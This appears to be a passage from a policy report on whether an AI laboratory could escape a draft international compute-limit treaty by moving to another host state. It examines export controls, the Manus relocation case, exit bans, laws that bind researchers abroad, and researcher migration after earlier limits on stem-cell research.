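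A laboratory also needs chips for work other than the final training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development, mostly experiments, and about $2 billion to serving users. A government-backed laboratory could do without users, but it would still need to run experiments. If it could use only a fifth of its 100,000 H100s for the final run, the run would take about two years on the slower assumptions.

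A host needs very little computing power to break the draft treaty's limit, and many countries already have enough. Matching a frontier model of 2025, however, takes tens of thousands of recent chips in one place. Outside the United States and China, few governments have that many or expect to get them soon, and several of those that do are in the Gulf.

### Four possible hosts

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland are all rich, stable enough to attract foreign staff, and small compared with the leading members of a coalition. None has offered to shelter a laboratory from an AI agreement.

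| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip licence | Not needed by government agencies, nor by two Emirati firms until April 2027 | Needed; the US can revoke it | Needed since November 2026, except by US-headquartered buyers | Not generally needed |
| Data centres | 1 GW begun, 5 GW planned | 84 MW project; target of over 6 GW by 2034 | About 1.4 GW in 2024; little spare land | One large public supercomputer; costly to expand |
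| Capital | Several large sovereign funds | Public Investment Fund | Temasek and GIC, both state investors | Private wealth and pension funds |
| Protection | Close US defence partner, but within Iran's range | US ally outside NATO, also within Iran's range | Strong forces of its own and close US ties | Neutral, with NATO members on most sides |
| Residence | Ten-year "golden" visas | Premium residency for specialists | Five-year pass for top earners | 8,500 work permits a year for non-Europeans (2025) |

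### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a state-backed AI company, leads the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and the campus is expected to cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). A gigawatt could power about 500,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, at roughly two kilowatts each. If performance scaled perfectly with the number of chips, they could repeat Grok 4's training in under five days.

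*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule the US Commerce Department issued in July 2026, gives the UAE the export status of a close ally but still requires a licence for advanced AI chips. Emirati government agencies are exempt from that requirement, as are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027, after which they must either have become American companies or have obtained new approval. Anyone else can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

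Nobody seems to know what becoming an American company would involve for G42. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) quotes export-control specialists who had never seen such a clause. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, and G42 has held exploratory talks about a sale. June Park, a political economist interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

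The conditions of the licence exemption favour a company that places work abroad over one that moves abroad. OpenAI could put a training cluster in Abu Dhabi today, through a subsidiary, without a chip licence. If it moved its headquarters there, it would no longer be an American company and would presumably lose the exemption. Emigrants who founded a new company would need approval from the US government, whose restrictions they were trying to escape. They might do better as employees of an Emirati government agency, which can import chips freely, although the exemption does not cover the agency's contractors. The United States could still forbid a particular project under its separate controls on end uses and end users.

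The UAE also relies on the United States for defence. It has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status that only India shares, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran when it relaxed the chip rules. The war has also put data centres in the Gulf at risk. In March 2026 strikes damaged two of Amazon's sites in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. A laboratory could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, but it could not quickly replace a damaged cluster.

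### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns Humain, which is planning an 84-megawatt computing project with Nvidia, enough to power about 40,000 GB300s. In 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for Humain and the same number for the UAE's G42, but Saudi Arabia did not receive the standing exemption that the UAE got in 2026. Washington can revoke the Saudi licence for a particular product or user, and Park warns that it "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference in treatment partly to defence ties and partly to enforcement. An American export-control officer works in the UAE, but it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

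Qatar may soon have more chips than either country received in 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar on 23 November 2026. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres that American companies own, and the rest, at least 100,000, to QAI, which the Qatari state owns. Even if QAI's chips were no faster than H100s, 100,000 would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. The chips still have to be delivered and installed, so the United States has time to withdraw its approval.

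### Singapore

Singapore's main attractions are its universities, its reputation for predictable government and the AI company offices already there. OpenAI has committed S$300 million ($234 million) to the local industry and opened its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States, according to The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*, a summary of a Fortune report. The government is building Kampong AI, an AI district with housing, which should open in 2028. Applied laboratories adapt models for customers, so their staff would not necessarily know how to train a frontier model.

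Singapore's weak points as a host are space and power. It paused the construction of new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and in 2024 its government planned to add at least 300 megawatts to the existing 1.4 gigawatts. An addition of 300 megawatts would be less than a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE.

Chips have also become harder to import. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert them to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but their imports must be reported every month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Here too, an American laboratory can get chips more easily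 by opening a branch than by moving its headquarters abroad. Singapore also depends on trade with both leading members of the imagined coalition, and having its headquarters there did not protect the start-up Manus when China objected to its sale to Meta.

### Switzerland

A Swiss public project has already trained a model with more computation than the draft treaty would allow. In September 2025, two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the Alps supercomputer with 15 trillion word fragments. At six operations per parameter per fragment, the training comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly six times the treaty's limit.

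Switzerland also has many of the researchers a laboratory would need, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ some in Zurich. It has the easiest access to chips of the four, because the United States does not enforce its general licence requirement for shipments there. This access is recent and depends on American policy. The abandoned Biden rule would have capped Swiss chip imports, and the United States formally withdrew it only in November 2026.

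Despite its neutrality, Switzerland would probably bargain with a coalition that objected to its hosting a few hundred AI researchers. It adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. When the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, including watches and machinery, in August 2025, Switzerland negotiated it down to 15% within months, partly by promising large Swiss investments in America.

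### What a host would gain and risk

A host could get a share in the laboratory and early use of its models, for business or for its armed forces. It could also offer to close the laboratory in return for chips, aid or a security guarantee from the coalition. Leicht argues that countries with data centres gain influence over everyone who depends on those centres. A country or group of countries that could switch off a tenth of the world's capacity for running models, for instance, could push up prices everywhere. A displaced laboratory would give its host less of this influence, because the coalition's markets would not rely on the laboratory's models.

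The host would risk its supply of chips, its trade and its defence in return for these gains. It would also be closest to any accident at the laboratory and any bombing of it. The UAE is the clearest example, because it would risk a five-gigawatt campus and American protection in wartime to shelter a laboratory that might use a small fraction of the campus. Most of what makes the Gulf attractive to a laboratory comes from the United States. China is the obvious alternative supplier of chips, but it would be on the same side as the United States if it had also joined the agreement.

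Researchers who relocated would depend on the host for their visas, electricity and safety, and they could not appeal to the country they had left. The host could take over the laboratory or trade it away once its own engineers had learned enough. People who want to leave because they dislike government control might hesitate to accept these risks.

Hosting would therefore make sense for a small, rich state only if it expected something extraordinary from the laboratory soon. The argument is weakest in the case that matters most, when a government believes superintelligence is two years away and might accept any sanction to get it.

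### The case for a determined host

Such a government could afford to host a laboratory. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over $1 trillion. Sanctions could freeze much of that wealth abroad, but a host could buy the chips beforehand and keep enough cash at home to run them.

Chips that are already installed are a bigger problem for the coalition. The US rule of November 2026 extends some control to them by requiring a licence when a data centre anywhere provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other listed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already abroad may need new authorisation if their use changes. The coalition could write a similar rule for displaced laboratories.

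The threshold would have to be much lower, though. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 H100s, which with ideal scaling would pass the draft treaty's limit in 15 days. The legal basis is also uncertain, because the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as outside its export rules and, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

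A licence requirement works through the threat to withhold further shipments, since it cannot shut down chips a host already has. A host that planned to finish its work before those chips wore out might ignore the threat. It might also seize the American-owned chips on its territory, much as several Gulf governments took control of foreign oil companies in the 1970s. Doing so could triple the Qatari state's stock of chips.

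American policy may push the Gulf towards owning more of its computing power. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, and The National suggests this could speed up home-grown development in the Gulf. If American companies owned fewer data centres there, they could withdraw or disable fewer chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the Gulf's autonomy to grow anyway through cheap energy, its own capital and open models, but within the American system.

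Rivalry between the United States and China could also protect a host state. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and a Gulf state that lost access to American chips could ask China for replacements. An agreement that both powers supported would remove this option, but the option would return if they fell out, since each would want the laboratory on its own side.

A state with nuclear weapons would be harder to pressure. Israel built them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept American support while doing so, though it still depends on the United States for much of its military equipment. It also has many experienced engineers, and Nvidia's partners plan to install more than 200,000 of the company's chips there by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal. India also stayed outside the treaty and depends less on any single patron. Either country would probably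 be a more durable refuge than Switzerland or Singapore, if its government wanted to host a laboratory.

### Smuggled chips

A host that could not buy chips might smuggle them. The best evidence comes from China, where American restrictions have created a large black market. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods directly. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a single case involving H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, which would be about 5,000 chips at the H100's price.

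These figures are large enough to worry a coalition. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example are less than 1% of the median estimate. They would fill about 125 servers, which would fit in one or two shipping containers. Smuggling 100,000 chips to one site would be much harder, but the Chinese estimates do not rule it out.

China, however, is an unusually good market for chip smugglers. It has thousands of buyers, long trade routes through its neighbours, and companies that can repair the hardware without Nvidia's help. Its government also has little reason to enforce American export rules. If China joined an agreement, its police would look for the same shipments as the Americans, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The newest systems are also harder to hide, because Nvidia sells many of them as liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne.

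Transit countries are also tightening enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Smuggling is therefore a more plausible source of chips for a laboratory that only wants to exceed the limit than for one that wants to catch up with the frontier.

### European offers

European governments courted American laboratories in 2026 because of the companies' disputes with Washington, not because of an AI agreement. Britain has had the most success. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced London offices for 800 people weeks after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and that OpenAI said it would double its London staff from 200. Feryal Clarke, a former AI minister, said the government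 was working on new visa arrangements for American companies' overseas staff. But in April OpenAI shelved plans for a British data centre because of energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law.

Austria suggested that the EU should use Europe's legal stability to attract Anthropic. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that this is enough, because a company that moved would still need American suppliers. He puts the American share of the world's frontier AI compute at about three quarters, and American companies' share of Europe's cloud market at around 70%.

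Leicht suggests that a more serious offer would include long-term government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign funds, lower corporate taxes, quick permits for power plants, and copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. He would make the offer quietly, because a public campaign would force Anthropic to refuse and would invite retaliation from the US government.

None of this would help a laboratory escape an agreement that the European states had joined, as they probably would. Inspectors could visit a cluster in France or Britain just as they could visit one in Texas. The offers might even help the coalition, because researchers who wanted to leave the United States for political reasons could find lawful work in another member country.

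If Europe stayed out of the agreement, it would be the strongest host. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The coalition's chip factories would still need machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the coalition could not cut Europe off without damaging its own chip supply.

### Ships, charter cities and orbit

Some people hope to avoid host governments altogether. In October 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, a website advertised barges in international waters, each carrying 10,000 H100s. The company behind it, Del Complex, was an artist's invention, but the engineering is plausible on a small scale. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts with cooling, which a ship's generators can supply. A hundred thousand would need about 140 megawatts, more than the largest cruise ships generate.

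A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and any navy may board a ship that flies no flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register much of the world's shipping, and all three have agreements with the United States that speed up the boarding of ships suspected of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. A coalition could ask them for similar agreements covering ships suspected of carrying AI chips. A ship in port is also subject to local law.

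Britain dealt with a similar problem in the 1960s, when Radio Caroline and other stations broadcast pop music from ships outside its waters. Parliament responded in 1967 by making it a crime for British people to work for, supply or advertise on the stations, rather than by boarding the ships. Most of the stations closed. Caroline kept going with supplies from the Netherlands until 1968, when a Dutch company towed its ships away over unpaid bills. A rule against assisting displaced AI laboratories would work in much the same way, and would have the same gap if one convenient country stayed outside the agreement.

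Charter cities are districts with their own business rules, but they remain part of the country that creates them. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, had its own regulations and courts for commercial disputes, while Honduran criminal law still applied. In 2022 Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones, and in 2024 its Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional. A charter city is bound by any AI agreement its country has joined. In a country that has not joined, a charter city might offer a laboratory faster permits but no more protection than the rest of the country.

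With a host state's consent, another state can also keep computers on the host's territory under its own law. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission, and EnterpriseAM reports that the Emiratis are interested in similar "digital embassies". A state outside the agreement could use one in a member state to hide training from inspectors there, unless the agreement required members to refuse such arrangements. The host would still control the power supply and could notice if an embassy used as much electricity as a town.

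Orbital data centres are still experimental. Starcloud, an American company, launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small model on it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. American citizens also need a US licence to launch a rocket from another country. A laboratory in orbit would therefore need a non-party to register its satellites and a launch provider willing to carry them. The coalition could track every satellite from the ground.

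## How far a home state's power follows companies and people abroad

A host state can give a laboratory chips, electricity and residence permits, but the home government can still put pressure on the people who move there through their passports and their relatives, investments and business partners elsewhere. The case of Manus comes closest to testing this power. Manus, an AI start-up, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to an American company, but China then ordered the sale undone.

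### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. A Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, released it in March 2025, and the American firm Benchmark soon invested. The US Treasury reportedly looked into that investment because American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI (Gordon 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). By becoming a Singaporean company, Manus could ease this problem and perhaps gain access to advanced chips.

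The founders of Manus AI moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, and the headquarters followed that summer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the company transferred 40 core engineers out of 120 employees and laid off the rest. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, instead cites press reports that most of the staff in China moved. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, so if the figure of 40 is right, its staff more than doubled in about six months.

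On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more. China had taken no publicly known action against the move to Singapore, but on 8 January 2026 its Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, investment and data. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The legal form of this restriction is unclear. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal called it guidance rather than a formal ban. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman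 said he was unaware of the matter.

On 27 April the commission's security-review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and its earlier investors had received their share of the price. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (Hoje Macau, 2026) reports that most of the former investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, arranged with the managers to buy Manus back at about the price Meta had paid. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (Global Times, 2026).

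In October, Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, and both founders were free to travel again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). In early December, the company was still in Singapore with more than a hundred employees and had kept its business in Japan and San Francisco, the same newspaper reported in *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

### What China reversed and what it did not

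China reversed the sale of Manus but left the company in Singapore. China regained some influence, since Chinese investors now dominate the company's ownership. All 17 jobs Manus advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market.

The decision gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal against it, so lawyers have had to infer the reasoning. Zhou (2026), a Chinese lawyer, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials looked at where the technology, staff and data came from rather than where the company was registered. Chambers points out that the decision refers to the "Manus project", not to shares in a Singaporean company. On this reading, the research in Beijing, the move and the sale were one continuous matter, all covered by a law on investment made "directly or indirectly" in China.

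A party to an AI agreement could make a similar claim over a laboratory whose methods the party's own companies had developed. To enforce the claim, it would need leverage over someone involved. China had leverage over the founders, who came when it summoned them, and over the Chinese investors. It may also have had leverage over Meta, which earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, even though China blocks its apps. It is not known which of these mattered most. China would have had much less leverage over a laboratory that was funded by a host government, had no plans to sell itself, and had founders who stayed out of China.

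Summoning people home also works best the first time, because founders who have read about Xiao and Ji may decline an invitation to Beijing. Those who decline would risk not seeing their families for years.

The order could not undo what Meta had learned. Manus's staff had worked inside Meta for months before Meta separated the data systems. Manus later deleted some user data, but Chambers doubts that a company can completely delete data it has already shared, and engineers cannot be made to forget how a system works. Enforcement was also slow. Eight months passed between the sale and Manus's return to independence. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about that time. A home state that took as long to act against a relocated laboratory could win its case after the training run had finished.

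Manus is also not known for training frontier models. At its launch it relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its engineers could leave Beijing without relocating a large training cluster. The case is therefore good evidence about moving staff and ownership, but not about moving frontier training.

### China's limits on travel

China has since tried to stop important people from leaving. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities decide who needs approval by how important they think a person is to the country, rather than by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government seems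 to know how many people need it.

The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in the autumn, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. This makes it harder to use a conference abroad as the first step in emigrating with a family. All these reports rely on unnamed sources.

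A separate set of published rules took effect on 15 September. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". The rules also cover misconduct abroad, according to The News International's *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security* (2026). A researcher who works for a foreign laboratory might therefore be unable to leave again after a visit home. The Washington Post reports that officials also ordered at least one other AI start-up, MiroMind, not to send staff and research out of China.

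These limits are strongest against people who are already prominent and still live in China. Promising students are not on any list, and the Business Times notes that the policy may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Gordon expects some founders to set up their companies abroad from the start. Singapore still attracts such companies. According to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong*, Moonshot AI and StepFun, two Chinese developers of large models, have set up entities there.

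### Laws that bind individuals

The United States has no comparable system of travel approvals for private researchers. It relies on rules about what people may share and whom they may help.

| Rule | Whom it binds | How the state enforces it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deemed-export rule | Anyone in the United States who shares controlled technology with a foreign national | Licences, employers' declarations on visa forms, prosecution | Published research, and methods on no control list |
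| US-persons rule of 2022 | US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone inside the United States | Employers withdraw staff; prosecutors can charge offenders | Foreigners who have left, and people who give up US citizenship |
| Secrecy law | People with access to government secrets | Security clearances, waiting periods, prison | Most staff of private laboratories |
| Trade-secret law | Anyone who takes an employer's confidential information | Lawsuits and prosecution | General skill, and defendants whom no court can reach |
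| China's travel approvals | People the authorities have listed, and some of their relatives | Checks before departure | People already abroad |

Under the US deemed-export rule, a company in California that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer is treated as exporting it to China, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States or a refugee there. The company needs a licence if exporting the code to China would require one, and must declare on the engineer's visa application whether it needs one. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rules also cover conversations abroad, so an American who explains controlled technology to colleagues in Abu Dhabi may be exporting it too.

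The rule would currently do little against emigrants who know how to train language models. The control lists cover subjects such as the design of advanced chips but generally not training methods, and anything already published is exempt. A government could add training methods to the lists, but it would then need to license much of its own AI workforce, because so many of those workers are foreign.

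Secrecy law is stricter but covers few people in private laboratories. In China, people with access to state secrets must wait, usually six months to three years, after leaving their posts before they may travel abroad or take certain jobs. A joint project could impose a similar waiting period as a condition of employment. A researcher's knowledge would lose much of its value over three years if progress were fast, but less if a ceiling had halted progress at the frontier.

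Trade-secret law works well against people who take files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a private account while setting up a company in China. Police arrested him in California in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. If he had moved to China before Google noticed, an American court probably could not have tried him.

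The law works less well against people who take only what they know. In 2011 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sued Liang Mong-song, a former research director who had gone to work for its Korean rival Samsung. After four years Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The lawsuit did not stop him from becoming joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2017, and he helped it make much more advanced chips.

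Contracts can also delay people's moves. Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses in Britain that keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, and Chinese law allows such clauses to last up to two years. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce them against employees.

### The Americans in China's chip industry

The best precedent for the draft treaty's do-not-assist rule is a US export control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required US persons to obtain a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even when no American product was involved. "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States.

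Companies obeyed within days. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Three American suppliers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, and YMTC asked its American employees in important technical roles to leave. Naura, a Chinese equipment company, told its American engineers to stop taking part in research. The US government later explained that it did not mean to cover clerical work, and in 2023 it exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States and allied countries.

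The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them stayed, so a widely shared claim that every American in the industry had resigned overnight was exaggerated. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, remained in charge of his company and gave up his American citizenship. AMEC's report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

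The rule worked quickly because large employers with American business to lose enforced it. A laboratory of emigrants would have no such employer. The rule did not stop Chinese chipmaking, and in 2023 Huawei began to sell a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Liang was not covered because he is Taiwanese. The rule also targeted one country's industry rather than an activity that both great powers had banned, so Americans who changed nationality, as Yin did, still had a powerful country to go to. Changing nationality would not have helped him under an agreement that included China.

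### Reaching people who stay abroad

The case of the chess champion Bobby Fischer shows what can happen to Americans who ignore US sanctions. In 1992 he played a match in Yugoslavia for more than $3 million, although the US government had warned him that this would violate its sanctions. He never returned to the United States, and American prosecutors never brought him to trial. Japan detained him for eight months, starting in 2004, for travelling on a revoked American passport, but Iceland gave him citizenship and he lived there until he died.

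The case of Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer living in Singapore, is closer to that of an AI researcher who moves abroad. In 2019 he gave a talk about blockchains in North Korea after the State Department had refused him permission to go. Much of what he said was available on the internet. Federal agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport seven months later, and he was sentenced to more than five years in prison. An emigrant who teaches banned AI methods might also be arrested and imprisoned, but only if he returns to his home country.

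Otherwise the home state has to ask for extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. It has treaties with Singapore and Switzerland, but countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, and a state that invited a laboratory would be unlikely to have made its work a crime. Emigrants face more risk when they travel. They would have to avoid entering any member state, even to change planes, which might keep them away from most conferences, customers and relatives.

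A government can also cancel a passport. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad. But cancelling a passport can leave people in the country where the government least wants them. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in 2013, after he leaked secret documents, and he remained in Russia, which later made him a citizen. The UAE has been able to grant citizenship to foreign scientists since 2021, so laboratory staff who lost their passports might soon get new ones.

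A home state's legal power is therefore strongest before people leave and in the first months afterwards, while they still have homes to sell and plans to return. It would probably deter researchers who are curious about an offer from abroad, but it would do less to stop the determined core of 10 to 15 people that a new laboratory needs.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, limits a state's power to forbid people to leave, even if its law is strongest before they go. It provides that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own." States may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified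 it.

The UN committee that monitors the covenant reads the exceptions narrowly. It said in 1999 that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive one that will work, and that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar rule, found against Russia in 2006 for refusing a travel passport to a man who had worked on rockets. The court noted that he could have passed on his secrets without travelling.

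That reasoning fits AI researchers less well. An emigrant is valuable to a new laboratory largely for his tacit knowledge, which he would pass on by working beside other people, so keeping him at home would prevent a transfer of knowledge that reading his letters would not. Those who believe that one superintelligence could kill everyone can also appeal to the rights of others, including the right to life, on which the rest depend.

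But a ban on leaving would have to be necessary, and a government could try narrower measures first. It could forbid the work without restricting travel, as the 2022 rule did. It could require notice before a researcher takes a job in a non-party, or ask a court to stop a particular person from leaving when there is evidence that a banned laboratory has recruited him. A general ban would also stop the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading companies from taking holidays or visiting dying parents abroad, though most would have no intention of joining a banned laboratory.

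An exit ban would also be politically awkward for the United States. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to many scientists on grounds of secrecy, and in 1974 Congress restricted trade with communist countries that did not let their citizens emigrate. American emergency powers do not allow the president to stop ordinary travel, so a broad exit ban would probably need a new law, which researchers would certainly challenge in court. China could enforce a ban far more easily, and to a large extent already does. Unless Congress changed the law, an agreement that relied on exit bans would therefore restrict Chinese researchers much more than American ones.

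### Where AI researchers come from

Foreign nationals are the hardest group for any home state to keep control of, and they make up much of the American AI workforce. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and academic authors differ from the staff of frontier companies, but there seems to be no better public count.

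The same study found that fewer researchers were moving to America.

| Top fifth of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. A 2025 study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had never studied or worked outside China. Such researchers have fewer contacts abroad, and the Chinese authorities can stop them at the border.

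Researchers who have settled in America mostly stay. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. This suggests that few people leave a place with good jobs and lawful research, but it is little evidence of what they would do if an agreement made that research illegal.

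American law no longer binds many of these researchers once they leave the country. A Chinese citizen on a work visa counts as a US person while he is in California but not once he has moved to Abu Dhabi. China could still prosecute him if he visited, question his parents, or refuse him a new passport. If both countries joined an agreement and each bound its own citizens abroad, together they would cover roughly three quarters of the top researchers at American institutions, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for citizenship. Adding India, Britain, Canada and the European Union would cover many of the rest. Bringing China into the agreement might therefore do more to bind America's AI researchers than any new American law. But it would also mean asking China to pursue people who may have left to get away from its government, and courts in other member states might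 refuse to hand them over.

Visas are a more immediate problem, because many foreign researchers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on their jobs. Someone who loses such a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. If a ceiling forced frontier laboratories to close, it could drive out some of the people the coalition most wanted to keep track of, just as permissive states began to recruit them. Extending their visas would be easier than tracking them abroad, and it would not restrict anyone's right to leave.

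## Whether scientists moved when stem-cell and cloning research was restricted

Biology offers some evidence of how many researchers leave when a government restricts their work. Since the late 1990s, governments have limited research on stem cells from human embryos, the cloning of children, and the editing of genes that children inherit. A few scientists moved to more permissive countries, as people had warned each time, but most stayed, largely because they could find lawful ways to continue at home.

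### The American funding limit of 2001

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about five days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them normally destroys the embryo. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The team used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

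On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves) but not on new ones. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) points out that the policy did not restrict private, state or local funding, so scientists could still legally create new lines with money from those sources.

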